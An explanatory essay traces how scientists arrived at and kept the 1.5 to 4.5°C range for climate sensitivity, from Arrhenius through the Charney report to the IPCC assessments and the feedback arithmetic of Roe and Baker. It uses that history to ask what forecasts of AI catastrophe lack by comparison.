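# How agreement on climate sensitivity formed, and what AI risk lacks by comparison

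## What climate sensitivity measures and why it is compared with AI risk

Climate sensitivity, or equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) in full, is the warming in degrees Celsius that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed doubled. Before industrialisation the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so the doubled level is 560. Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*, expected the world to reach that level around 2060 if nobody acted to cut emissions.

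In 1979, a report from the US National Academy of Sciences put climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Later assessments stayed close to that range for four decades, until the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, narrowed it to a likely 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. The range is still wide, but most specialists accept it and can explain what evidence supports each end. People who study the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence have no such range.

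### An experiment nobody will run

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is how much the global temperature would rise if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level and stayed there until the climate reached equilibrium. The climate is in equilibrium when the energy arriving from the sun and the energy leaving for space balance, averaged over several centuries.

*The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, the chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in the IPCC's 2021 report, specifies which responses to warming count toward climate sensitivity. The definition holds the carbon dioxide concentration fixed, so it excludes any extra carbon dioxide that warming soils or seas give off. It also excludes the shrinking of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, which can take thousands of years. The list of responses that count has changed over time. The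 1979 estimate assumed fixed vegetation and ice sheets, whereas the 2021 chapter lets vegetation and natural airborne particles respond to the warming. The effects of the added processes roughly cancel, so including them changed the uncertainty but not the central estimate.

In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, a review the IPCC authors drew on, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) suspect that vague or mismatched definitions made some earlier estimates look more contradictory than they were. They also point out that every measure of sensitivity describes a hypothetical scenario the Earth has never gone through, so researchers can't measure ECS directly. They infer it from things they can observe or reconstruct, such as the warming so far, how cold the last ice age was and the behaviour of clouds, and they need a theory to relate this evidence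 to the hypothetical scenario.

### Forcing, feedback and one division

The theory is based on the Earth's energy budget. Sunlight brings energy in, while reflected light and heat radiation carry it out. The Earth sends an average of about 239 watts of heat radiation to space per square metre of surface. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the outgoing heat, so just after its concentration doubles, the planet loses less energy than it gains. Radiative forcing is the size of that gap before the surface has warmed in response. Forster and colleagues put it at 3.93 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, which is under 2 per cent of the outgoing heat. Their figure includes quick adjustments, such as changes in cloud cover, that the gas causes even without surface warming.

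A warmer planet radiates more, and this closes the gap. The feedback parameter, λ, is the number of extra watts per square metre that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.3, the surface must warm until 1.3 times the warming equals the forcing:

ΔT = F / λ = 3.93 / 1.3 ≈ 3.0°C

That is the IPCC's best estimate of ECS. While the gap is still open, the same budget reads N = F − λΔT, where N is the energy the planet is still gaining, and ECS is the value of ΔT at which N falls to zero. (Sign conventions vary. λ is positive here; Forster and colleagues write the same quantity as a negative α, and Sherwood and colleagues as a negative λ.)

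When researchers estimate climate sensitivity from physical processes, λ contributes roughly three times as much uncertainty as the forcing. If the surface and the air above it warmed by the same amount everywhere and nothing else changed, λ would be 3.22, a value that comes from the physics of how warm bodies radiate. Doubling carbon dioxide would then cause only 1.2°C of warming. The rest of the warming comes from feedbacks, which are changes caused by warming that in turn increase or reduce it.

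Water vapour is the strongest of these feedbacks, because warmer air holds more of it and it is itself a greenhouse gas. Changes in the lapse rate, the rate at which air cools with height, offset part of this effect, because the upper air in the tropics warms more than the surface and radiates the extra heat to space. Melting snow and sea ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds both shade the surface and trap heat, and warming changes them in ways that on balance add to the warming, for example by thinning low cloud over subtropical seas.

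Subtracting the chapter's central values from 3.22 one after another shows the warming build up.

| Processes included | λ (W/m² per °C) | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform warming only | 3.22 | 1.2°C |
| Add water vapour and lapse rate (1.30) | 1.92 | 2.0°C |
| Add snow and ice (0.35) | 1.57 | 2.5°C |
| Add clouds (0.42) | 1.15 | 3.4°C |
| Add vegetation, natural particles and other gases (−0.01) | 1.16 | 3.4°C |

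The sum is 3.4°C, slightly above the best estimate, because it uses only knowledge of physical processes. Forster and colleagues combined that result with evidence from the temperature record, ancient climates and statistical relationships across climate models, and the combined evidence implies the λ of 1.3 used above.

The last column depends on the order of the rows because each feedback acts on warming that the others have already enlarged. Clouds seem to add 0.9°C, but the same 0.42 watts would add about 0.2°C if clouds were the only feedback. Dividing by λ also means that equal errors in λ in opposite directions change ECS by different amounts. The chapter's very likely range for the cloud feedback, the widest of any in the table, runs from −0.10 to 0.94. With everything else unchanged, the high value raises ECS by nearly three degrees, to 6.1°C, while the low value lowers it by about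 one, to 2.3°C. This asymmetry is a large part of the reason scientists have found it much easier to exclude a very low sensitivity than a very high one.

### Equilibrium, effective and transient

Even in a simulation, the full experiment takes a lot of computing. A climate model, which uses physical equations to simulate the atmosphere and ocean in three dimensions, needs more than a thousand simulated years to settle. Modellers usually quadruple the carbon dioxide all at once instead, run the model for 150 years, and plot the planet's energy imbalance against its warming. They then draw a straight line through the points and extend it to where the imbalance would be zero, which gives the eventual warming. Halving that gives the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide.

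The result is an effective sensitivity, an estimate of ECS that assumes the feedbacks seen over a limited period stay the same until the climate settles. Researchers who work from historical temperatures often make the same assumption. It isn't quite right, because feedbacks change as warming spreads to new parts of the ocean. Sherwood and colleagues examined a set of very long simulations in which CO2 was quadrupled, and found that the final warming per doubling was typically 17 per cent above the effective value. For a single doubling, they estimated an average gap of 6 per cent, with an uncertainty of 20 per cent either way. They still based their assessment on effective sensitivity, because it is available from many models and covers the time span that matters most to people alive now.

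The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year for 70 years. It is always smaller than ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat at that point. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.8°C for TCR and 3°C for ECS. The real planet is also still gaining heat. From 2006 to 2018 it took in about 0.79 watts per square metre more than it lost, and most of that energy went into the ocean.

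Some researchers regard TCR as the better guide for policy because real-world concentrations rise gradually. Sherwood and colleagues answer that effective sensitivity better predicts how much different models warm over this century under high emissions. The two sides disagree about which number to use, but both can state exactly what each number means and convert roughly from one to the other.

### Agreement on a range

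In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. There is therefore up to a one in three chance that the true value lies outside the likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and up to a one in ten chance that it lies outside the very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The IPCC separately uses "confidence" to grade the evidence and agreement behind a statement. Forster and colleagues have only medium confidence in the 5°C limit, because they could not rule out higher values, but high confidence in the other three limits.

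Climate scientists agreed on a range and its probability. A researcher whose own work points to 2.6°C and another whose work points to 3.8°C can both accept these without having to accept 3.0°C. The range still excludes many values. An estimate of 1°C, for example, conflicts with the IPCC's judgement that ECS is "virtually certain" to exceed 1.5°C, which is the strongest expression on its scale. By contrast, the 1979 report attached no probability to its range, so a reader could not tell how unlikely a value of 5°C was thought to be.

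Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate by Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge that halving the uncertainty in climate sensitivity would save about $10 trillion on average. The estimate relies on the generous assumption that governments would respond to the information in the best possible way.

The better-known consensus that humans are causing global warming does not settle climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Forster and colleagues calculate that human activity warmed the planet by about 1.29°C between 1750 and 2019, while changes in the sun and volcanoes together contributed about −0.02°C. A person can accept both figures and still not know whether a doubling would bring 2°C or 5°C, because particles from pollution have hidden an uncertain share of the greenhouse warming and the ocean is still warming in response. For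 AI, the corresponding questions would be whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe at all and how probable one is. Two people can agree that a catastrophe is possible and still disagree widely about its probability.

### The question about AI

AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss, caused by advanced AI. Some surveys and forecasters count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control over the future, so a probability is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. These differences in definition probably explain some of the disagreement among experts, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the experts' probabilities differ by orders of magnitude.

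Comparing that spread with a range of 2.5 to 4°C is a little unfair to the AI forecasters, because ECS is a quantity and they are estimating the probability of an event. A closer match would be the probability that sensitivity exceeds some dangerous value, which climate scientists estimate less reliably. From physical processes alone, the 2021 chapter implies roughly one chance in six that ECS is above 5.1°C. With all the evidence combined, the chance of a value above 5°C drops to about one in twenty, though the chapter gives that upper limit only medium confidence. The estimated chance of very high sensitivity therefore changes by a factor of about three depending on which evidence is included, which is a real weakness but far smaller than the gap between AI forecasters.

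Climate scientists also faced a hard problem. They had only one planet to study, could not run a controlled experiment on it, and knew their models were imperfect. Sherwood and colleagues concede that some of the judgements in their assessment are unavoidably subjective, and that individual scientists generally understand only one or a few strands of the evidence in full. Critics often raise similar difficulties with forecasts of AI risk, but they did not prevent agreement in climate science.

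Climate scientists were able to converge because they had a quantity with a written definition and physical laws connecting it to things they could measure. They also had observational records, some reaching back millions of years, and several methods of estimating the quantity, with largely independent errors. The purpose of the comparison is to determine whether AI risk has, or could acquire, a counterpart to any of these.

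## 1896 to 1979: how the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C was first drawn

Scientists estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide long before any government asked them to. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published a figure of 5 to 6°C while trying to explain the ice ages. Colleagues at the Physical Society of Stockholm had been arguing about what caused them, and Arrhenius suspected that a fall in carbon dioxide could have cooled the planet enough. The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C came in 1979, after others had supplied pieces his calculation lacked.

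### Moonlight and a steam engineer

Arrhenius needed to know how much of the Earth's heat radiation carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb. Nobody had measured this directly, and he could not afford the equipment. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground* (1896), he instead used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of heat from the full moon, taken in different seasons and with the moon at different heights in the sky. The readings were erratic, so he first had to group and rescale them. Rays from a low moon cross more air, and on humid nights they cross more water vapour, so he could then compare the readings to estimate how much each gas absorbs.

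Arrhenius then made a first estimate of the warming by balancing the heat that the ground and a single layer of air gain and lose. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so he assumed that relative humidity (moisture as a share of the most the air can hold) stayed constant, added the extra vapour and calculated again. His 1896 estimate therefore already included the water vapour feedback. He repeated the calculation for each ten-degree band of latitude and each season. For doubled carbon dioxide, he found that warming averaged over the year was 4.95°C just north of the equator and 6.05°C between 60 and 70 degrees north.

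Arrhenius also noticed that multiplying the carbon dioxide by the same factor adds about the same warming each time. Raising it to one and a half times the level of his day gave about 3.4°C of warming, and multiplying by one and a half again gave about 3.4°C more. He claimed this pattern only for the range he had examined, but it is why researchers can speak of the warming per doubling without giving a starting level.

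Arrhenius's calculation held clouds fixed, along with the heat that winds and ocean currents carry. He left melting snow out of his main figures, though he expected it to matter near the poles. His absorption data stopped at about one and a half times the existing carbon dioxide, so he extrapolated the figure for a doubling, which he thought was probably too high. He suggested that industry might one day warm the planet, but other scientists dismissed the idea as faulty, according to the American Institute of Physics' history *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026).

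Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the atmosphere at home, returned to the idea. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that burning fuel had added 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that about three quarters of it had stayed there. He calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003°C a year. He also compiled a temperature record from weather stations (147, by the IPCC's count), which showed warming of about 0.005°C a year (Perkowitz, 2021, *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate*). His method gave 2°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

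Callendar's figure of 2°C is inside the modern very likely range. In *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), their commentary on his paper, Archer and Pierrehumbert point out that he probably had better absorption data than Arrhenius but used a worse method. He held the air temperature fixed while the ground warmed, and he left out the water vapour feedback, one of the main processes involved. His result is therefore weak support for later estimates near the same value.

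George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the match between rising carbon dioxide and rising temperature "rather a coincidence". His doubt was more reasonable than his reputation suggests. Archer and Pierrehumbert note that scientists now think human influence first stood out from natural variability in the 1970s, so Callendar was probably wrong to see it in his record. The physical argument did not depend on that record, but in 1938 it was still too crude to persuade many people without it.

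### From a column of air to a globe

The theory got into worse trouble in 1963, when the German meteorologist Fritz Möller found that small changes in his assumptions led to very different warming at the surface. He concluded that the link between carbon dioxide and climate had become "very questionable". Mitchell's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, published by Carbon Brief, describes how Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald got around the problem by including convection. Möller had looked at radiation, but the surface also loses heat when warm air rises and carries it upwards. A calculation without convection leaves out much of what ties the ground's temperature to that of the air above.

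Manabe and Wetherald worked at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Princeton. In 1967 they represented the whole planet as one column of air and let convection link the surface to the lower atmosphere, so that the two warmed together. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, a review in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, credits this link, constant relative humidity and a sufficiently realistic treatment of radiation with producing the first credible estimates of climate sensitivity. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the column by 2.36°C, without the extreme results Möller had found. Assuming constant relative humidity, rather than a constant amount of vapour, almost doubled the column's sensitivity.

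Manabe and Wetherald's single-column model had no poles, snow line or winds, and they fixed its clouds in advance. Eight years later they published a three-dimensional simulation, *Effects of Doubling the CO2 Concentration on the Climate of a General Circulation Model* (1975). It covered a slice of one hemisphere, with a block of land beside a block of ocean. It had no seasons, its ocean stored no heat, and its clouds still could not respond to warming. Doubling CO2 warmed the slice by about 3°C on average, and by more at high latitudes, where snow retreated and stable air kept the added heat close to the surface.

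### Five days at Woods Hole

In 1977 President Carter urged Americans to shift from oil and gas to "plentiful coal". His science adviser, Frank Press, later asked the National Academy of Sciences what was known about carbon dioxide and climate. The Academy chose Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study. He and eight other scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July 1979, and some of them consulted further in the following weeks. The organisers looked beyond the Academy's own Climate Research Board in the hope of finding people without a settled view.

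*Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, concentrated on the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. James Hansen, then a climate modeller at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, thinks this choice is a large part of why the report aged well. In *Charney's Puzzle* (2024), a draft chapter of recollections, he argues that a forecast of warming over the coming decades would soon have proved wrong. The group expected the ocean to delay warming by decades, but later research found that the full delay runs to centuries. This mistake did not affect the group's estimate because it covered only the eventual warming, not how long it would take.

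The group estimated this eventual warming in two ways. The first was the division ΔT = F / λ.

Charney and colleagues put the forcing at 4 watts per square metre, accurate to within 25 per cent. Several methods of calculating it agreed, and researchers had tested those methods against laboratory measurements and, less directly, against satellite data. An interim report by another team had put the forcing at 6 to 8 watts, which Charney's group judged 1.5 to 2 times too large.

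If the planet simply warmed and radiated more, with nothing else changing, λ would be about 4 and a doubling would bring 1°C. Water vapour roughly halves λ when relative humidity stays constant, so the warming rises to 2°C. The group put the uncertainty in λ at this stage at 0.5 or more either way, because humidity, clouds and the rate at which air cools with height might all change. Shrinking snow and ice lower λ by somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, with 0.3 a likely value. Putting all this together, they estimated λ at 1.7 ± 0.8:

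- central value: 4 / 1.7 ≈ 2.4°C
- low end: 4 / 2.5 = 1.6°C
- high end: 4 / 0.9 ≈ 4.4°C, which the group gave as 4.5°C

The range of warming extends from 0.8°C below the central value to about 2°C above it, so from the start, high sensitivities were hard to rule out.

### Five runs from two models

The group gave more weight to the second route, which used three-dimensional climate models. It had five simulations, three from Manabe's team in Princeton (M1 to M3) and two from Hansen's in New York (H1 and H2). The two teams had built their models independently.

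| Run | Simulated world | Seasons | Clouds respond | Warming from doubled CO₂ | Status in July 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Idealised slice | No | No | About 3°C | Published in 1975 |
| M2 | Idealised slice | No | Yes | About 3°C | Manuscript |
| M3 | Realistic globe | Yes | No | About 2°C | Private communication |
| H1 | Realistic globe | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C | Research proposal |
| H2 | Realistic globe | No | Yes | 3.9°C | Private communication |

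Only M1 was in print when the group met. Manabe and Stouffer's *A CO2-climate sensitivity study with a mathematical model of the global climate* (1979), which described its successor, M3, appeared in *Nature* in November, four months later. M3 had simulated a quadrupling of CO2, so the group halved its warming to estimate the effect of a doubling. The group also had results from a British model but set them aside because its builders had fixed sea surface temperature in advance, and the group wanted to estimate surface temperature.

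Hansen spoke to the meeting by telephone. He remembers that Charney was pleased to find his model and Manabe's disagreeing, because a comparison could show which assumptions made the difference. Hansen was still learning how the feedbacks in his model worked, and his group took another three years to measure them. Water vapour and ice raised the warming in Hansen's model from 1.2 to 2.4°C, compared with 1.2 to 2.0°C in Manabe's global model, which kept its clouds fixed. Most of the remaining gap between the two models came from clouds.

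In July 1979 the group had to work from the models' design. They looked first at how each model handled rising moist air. In Manabe's, air mixed upwards only where it was both saturated and unstable, so too little water vapour reached the upper atmosphere. In Hansen's, clouds could rise through dry and stable layers without mixing with the surrounding air, so they climbed too high. When Hansen's team put a scheme like Manabe's into one of their own models, much less vapour and cloud reached those heights. The models also misplaced the edge of the snow and ice. Hansen's H1 put it too close to the equator, which exaggerated the warming from melting, and Manabe's M1 and M2 put it too close to the pole, which understated that warming.

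The group therefore expected the Princeton runs to be too low and the New York runs too high. They took 2°C from the first set as a lower bound and 3.5°C from H1, the more realistic of Hansen's two, as an upper bound. They had found no sign of a strong cooling effect from clouds, so they allowed only another 0.5°C for error on the low side. High clouds worried them more, and they allowed 1°C on the high side:

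- lower limit: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5°C
- upper limit: 3.5 + 1 = 4.5°C

They gave 3°C as the most probable value, which is the midpoint of the range, without a separate calculation to support it.

Working out which way each model erred was better than averaging five numbers, which would have given Manabe's three runs most of the weight for no good reason. But Charney and colleagues had to judge how large to make the two margins, and they called the bounds they took from the models "at best informed guesses".

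Their two routes gave similar ranges, 1.6 to 4.5°C and 1.5 to 4.5°C, although the likely values differed (2.4 and 3°C). The routes weren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group justified assuming constant relative humidity in the feedback calculation partly by citing model studies, and the same nine people judged the uncertainties in both. The simpler calculation was still a useful check, because it let the group explain in physical terms why the large models warmed by several degrees.

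### A range without odds

The report's summary gives the result as 3°C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". In older statistical usage, a probable error marks a range with an even chance of containing the true value, but the group did not say whether they meant this. Hansen recalls that Charney later put the chance at 50 per cent or more.

They were more confident that the warming would not be negligible. None of the simulations had produced a negligible figure, so the group looked for processes that the modellers might have missed or underestimated. Clouds were the obvious candidate. If clouds at every level increased by 1 per cent, the Earth would absorb about 0.9 watts less sunlight per square metre and lose about 0.5 watts less heat, a net cooling of 0.4 watts. At that rate, cloud would have to increase by about 10 per cent to cancel the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The group also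 considered changes in ocean currents, which they thought could shift warming between the tropics and the poles but would probably leave the total much the same.

In 1979, the Charney panel found nothing that would reduce the warming to a negligible amount, but conceded that it could never be sure it had not overlooked something. The concession mattered because the search depended on knowing what to look for, and little was then known about clouds, the most important process. The panel called cloud modelling one of the weakest links in the simulations, and warned that a model adjusted to reproduce the clouds of the time might still get the response to extra carbon dioxide wrong. Nobody had cloud observations detailed enough to check.

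### No visible warming, no forecast of fuel use

Neither route used observed global warming, and there was little to use. The National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* (2025) notes that in the 1970s, temperature records going back to the 1880s did not yet show a definite trend. *Historical Overview of Climate Change Science* (Le Treut, Somerville and colleagues, 2007) describes mid-1970s reports that the Northern Hemisphere had cooled over the previous three decades, which prompted a series of press articles about global cooling.

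Measurements did inform the estimate in other ways. Laboratory work supported the forcing, satellite readings supported the radiation calculations, and modellers could compare their simulated climates with the real one. But each of these tested only part of the argument. The nine scientists gave their estimate before anyone had seen the planet as a whole respond to added carbon dioxide by the amount the theory implied.

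Charney and colleagues also expected the warming to appear slowly, because they thought more of the ocean would absorb heat than researchers had usually assumed. The usual assumption was that only the top layer, about 70 metres deep, takes up heat quickly, in which case temperatures would catch up with the carbon dioxide in a decade or so. But across more than half of the ocean's surface, winds push water down into the layers beneath, and including those layers makes the ocean's capacity to absorb heat nearly ten times larger over a few decades. This would delay the eventual warming without reducing it.

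This delay made the estimate harder to test, since a lack of warming in the 1980s would not have refuted it. It also made waiting for proof more dangerous. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Climate Research Board, wrote in his foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." By the time the warming was obvious, the air might already contain enough carbon dioxide to make a large change unavoidable.

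The group took the rise in carbon dioxide as given and asked how the climate would respond. They declined to predict how much fuel people would burn, because that depended on the future of human society, which they did not consider themselves competent to forecast. Anyone hoping to estimate AI risk in the same way would have to find a similar way to divide the problem.

The range gives the warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, so it does not depend on how fast fossil fuel use grows or when the doubling happens. The few dates in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) show how uncertain that timing was. If fossil fuel use went on growing by about 4 per cent a year, carbon dioxide would double by about 2030. Growth of 2 per cent would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years, and if fuel use stayed at the 1979 level, it would not come until well into the twenty-second century.

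## 1979 to 2013: why the range hardly moved

The IPCC published five assessments between 1990 and 2013, and four of them gave the range that Charney's group had agreed in 1979. The exception was the fourth (AR4), which raised the lower limit from 1.5 to 2°C. The IPCC went back to 1.5°C six years later, in the fifth (AR5).

| Assessment | Range | Best estimate | Probability given for the range | Main evidence |
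|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C | None defined | Five runs from two climate models, and a sum of feedbacks |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None | More climate models, with measured warming as a guide to the best estimate |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None | Much the same |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | Likely | Mainly climate models |
| IPCC, 2007 (AR4) | 2–4.5°C | 3°C | Likely | Climate models, measured warming and past climates |
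| IPCC, 2013 (AR5) | 1.5–4.5°C | None | Likely | The same, with longer temperature and ocean records |

By 2007, researchers had tested the estimate against a century of temperature records, the cooling after large volcanic eruptions and the cold of the last ice age. Little of this evidence fitted a very low sensitivity, so the IPCC called a value below 1.5°C "very unlikely", meaning a chance of at most 10 per cent. It kept the upper limit at 4.5°C but said it could not exclude much higher values.

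Hausfather explains that the lower limit fell again in AR5 because studies of measured warming often gave values below 2°C, while climate models and studies of past climates rarely did. The IPCC gave no best estimate in that report because its lines of evidence disagreed. It put the chance of a value below 1°C at no more than 5 per cent, and the chance of one above 6°C at no more than 10 per cent.

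### The same numbers with a different meaning

The first and last rows of the table show the same range, but its meaning differs between them. If the "probable error" of 1979 meant an even chance that the true value lay inside the range, and the uncertainty followed a bell curve, the standard deviation was about 2.2°C. The 66 per cent chance given in 2013 implies about 1.6°C. On that reading, the uncertainty shrank by more than a quarter. This is only an illustration, because the real uncertainty is lopsided and Charney's group may have meant something else.

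Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Hausfather that the uncertainty given in 1979 was "way, way too small" for how little scientists knew then. In his view, learning more about the climate should have narrowed the range, but scientists also became better at judging their own uncertainty, which should have widened it, so the range hardly moved.

Dessler is probably right that the 1979 range was too narrow for the evidence behind it. Two models and nine people's judgement could not justify much confidence in the limits. But his account requires two separate improvements to have cancelled out almost exactly, several times in a row, so something else may also have kept the range in place.

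### Clouds

Clouds remained the main source of disagreement between climate models. In 1989, Robert Cess and colleagues ran the same simple warming test on 14 atmospheric models. The models gave similar results for clear skies, but their overall sensitivity varied about threefold, mostly because their clouds responded differently.

That same year, John Mitchell and colleagues at the UK Met Office showed how much a single model's result could shift when only its treatment of clouds changed. In the original model, doubling carbon dioxide caused 5.2°C of warming, which was above Charney's range. When they made the model keep track of the water and ice in its clouds and let the clouds' brightness respond, the warming fell to 1.9°C, near the bottom of the range.

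Modellers could not tell from theory which treatment of clouds was right, because several effects compete. As Hausfather explains, more low cloud would cool the surface and higher cloud tops would warm it. Cloud that moved towards the poles would block less sunlight, because the sun is weaker there. Clouds of droplets also reflect more light than clouds of ice. Many of these changes depend on air movements much smaller than the grid boxes that a climate model divides the atmosphere into, so modellers have to approximate them with simplified formulas.

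Satellites helped less than one might expect. They could measure how strongly the clouds of the 1980s cooled the planet, and modellers could adjust their clouds to match. But the cloud feedback is the change in that cooling for each degree of warming, and two models with similar clouds today can differ about that change. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) examined two sets of models in which the standard deviation of the cloud feedback was slightly under 0.4 watts per square metre per degree. After half a degree of warming, that is a difference of about 0.2 watts per square metre, less than a thousandth of the heat the Earth sends to space. Natural year-to-year variation in clouds easily hides a difference that small.

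Uncertainty about clouds therefore accounts for much of the width of the range, but it doesn't explain why high values were so much harder to exclude than low ones.

### The arithmetic of feedback

Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, of the University of Washington, thought that the lopsided shape came from the way feedbacks add up. Suppose that the 1.2°C of warming expected without feedbacks sets off changes that add more, in proportion to the total. If f is the share of the final warming that feedbacks supply, then:

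ΔT = 1.2 + f × ΔT

Solving for the warming gives:

ΔT = 1.2 / (1 − f)

This is the earlier division ΔT = F / λ in another form, with λ equal to 3.22 × (1 − f). The IPCC's later value of 1.3 for λ corresponds to an f of about 0.6. The warming rises faster and faster as f increases:

| f | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C |

As with λ, an error in f changes the estimated warming more in one direction than the other. Around an f of 0.6, an error of 0.1 either lowers the estimate by 0.6°C or raises it by 1°C. Roe and Baker express this through the gain, which is the total warming divided by the 1.2°C that would occur without feedbacks. The error in the gain is roughly the gain squared times any small error in f, so at a gain of 3, which corresponds to 3.6°C of warming, it is about nine times the error in f.

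They then assumed that the uncertainty in f follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The probability density for the warming is then:

h(ΔT) = [1 / (s√(2π))] × [1.2 / ΔT²] × exp{−½ [(1 − m − 1.2/ΔT) / s]²}

The 1.2/ΔT² term turns the symmetric curve for f into a lopsided one for temperature. The most likely values stay in the low single digits, but a long tail extends towards very large warming. Roe and Baker found that this formula matched the shape of many published estimates quite well, including some based on measured warming and past climates.

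The two sets of climate models gave a feedback factor f of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Water vapour and the lapse rate together contributed the largest part of f, but their contribution varied little between models. Clouds contributed less, about 0.2, but with a standard deviation of 0.11 or 0.12, so they caused most of the spread.

Roe and Baker argued that foreseeable progress in understanding feedbacks would do little to narrow the range, and they expected the next IPCC range to look much like the last. The table below uses the formula to check the first claim. It sets the average f at 0.65, as in one of their examples, and varies only its uncertainty. The column for values above 8°C includes cases where f is 1 or more, for which the formula would imply runaway warming.

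| Standard deviation of f | Chance of 4.5–8°C | Chance above 8°C | Total above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14% | 25% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 18% | 16% | 34% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 5% | under 0.1% | 5% |

Roe and Baker stressed the chance of a value just above the IPCC range, which is almost the same whether the standard deviation is 0.20 or 0.10. But the chance of extreme warming drops sharply as the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and below 0.10 the whole upper tail shrinks fast.

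Alexis Hannart and colleagues made a similar objection in 2009. Using ordinary measures of spread, they found that reducing the uncertainty in feedbacks reduces the uncertainty in sensitivity almost in proportion. The table supports this finding. The formula explains why the upper end is long, but the upper end would shorten if the uncertainty in feedbacks fell. In 2007 it was long because the models' standard deviation was still about 0.13, and nobody knew how to reduce it quickly.

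Roe and Armour (2011) list other critics of the lopsided curve, including Ilya Zaliapin and Michael Ghil. In 2010, Zaliapin and Ghil argued that feedbacks change as the planet warms and that a formula with a fixed f exaggerates the tail. Roe and Baker had already estimated that the known curvature in two processes, heat radiation and water vapour, had the same effect as lowering f by only 0.01 or 0.02. Removing the lopsidedness completely would take changes about 25 times as large. Roe and Baker conceded that other interactions might matter and would be much harder to measure.

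Measured warming could not rule out high sensitivity either, because pollution particles and the ocean's slow warming could have hidden much of a very sensitive climate's response. Knutti and Hegerl (2008) described the progress in narrowing the range as disturbingly small, and likewise attributed the difficulty of ruling out high values to the physics of the response and uncertainty in the forcing.

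Roe and Baker's forecast about the next IPCC range came true in 2013, but the long tail had little to do with it, because only the lower limit moved. The formula makes the old lower limit of 1.5°C look strange. A sensitivity of 4.5°C corresponds to an f of 0.73, which is 0.13 above the central 0.6, while 1.5°C corresponds to an f of 0.2, which is 0.4 below it. If errors in f were symmetrical and the chance of exceeding 4.5°C were one in six, the chance of a value below 1.5°C would be about one in 500. Scientists who kept both limits must either have had some other reason to think sensitivity could be that low, such as a strong cooling effect from clouds that the models had missed, or have kept the lower limit partly because it was already there.

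### The case for anchoring

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency to start from a given number and adjust it too little. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues used the word more broadly in their 1998 paper *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*. They argued that scientists had kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C while changing the reasoning behind it and what it represented, and that the fixed numbers helped modellers, other scientists and policymakers work together.

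*Boundary Objects* (Lahn, 2022) describes how the use of climate sensitivity changed. Modellers first used it to compare their models. Once they had to explain their results to governments, the spread between models became a summary of how much the real world might warm. At the first UN climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, IPCC chair Bert Bolin presented the range as one of the panel's key messages. Policymakers came to treat sensitivity as a measurable property of the planet, which created demand for better measurements.

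The IPCC's early reports partly support this thesis. In 1990 the IPCC had model results from 1.9 to 5.2°C and judged that they gave no good reason to change the accepted range. It thus required evidence to change the range but not to keep it. By the IPCC's later count, the models' average then fell from 3.8°C in 1995 to 3.5°C in 2001 and 3.3°C in 2007. Yet the IPCC's best estimate in 1995 was 2.5°C, well below the models' average, because the measured warming seemed to favour the lower half of the range. Even so, the evidence for the upper and lower limits had clearly changed more than the limits had.

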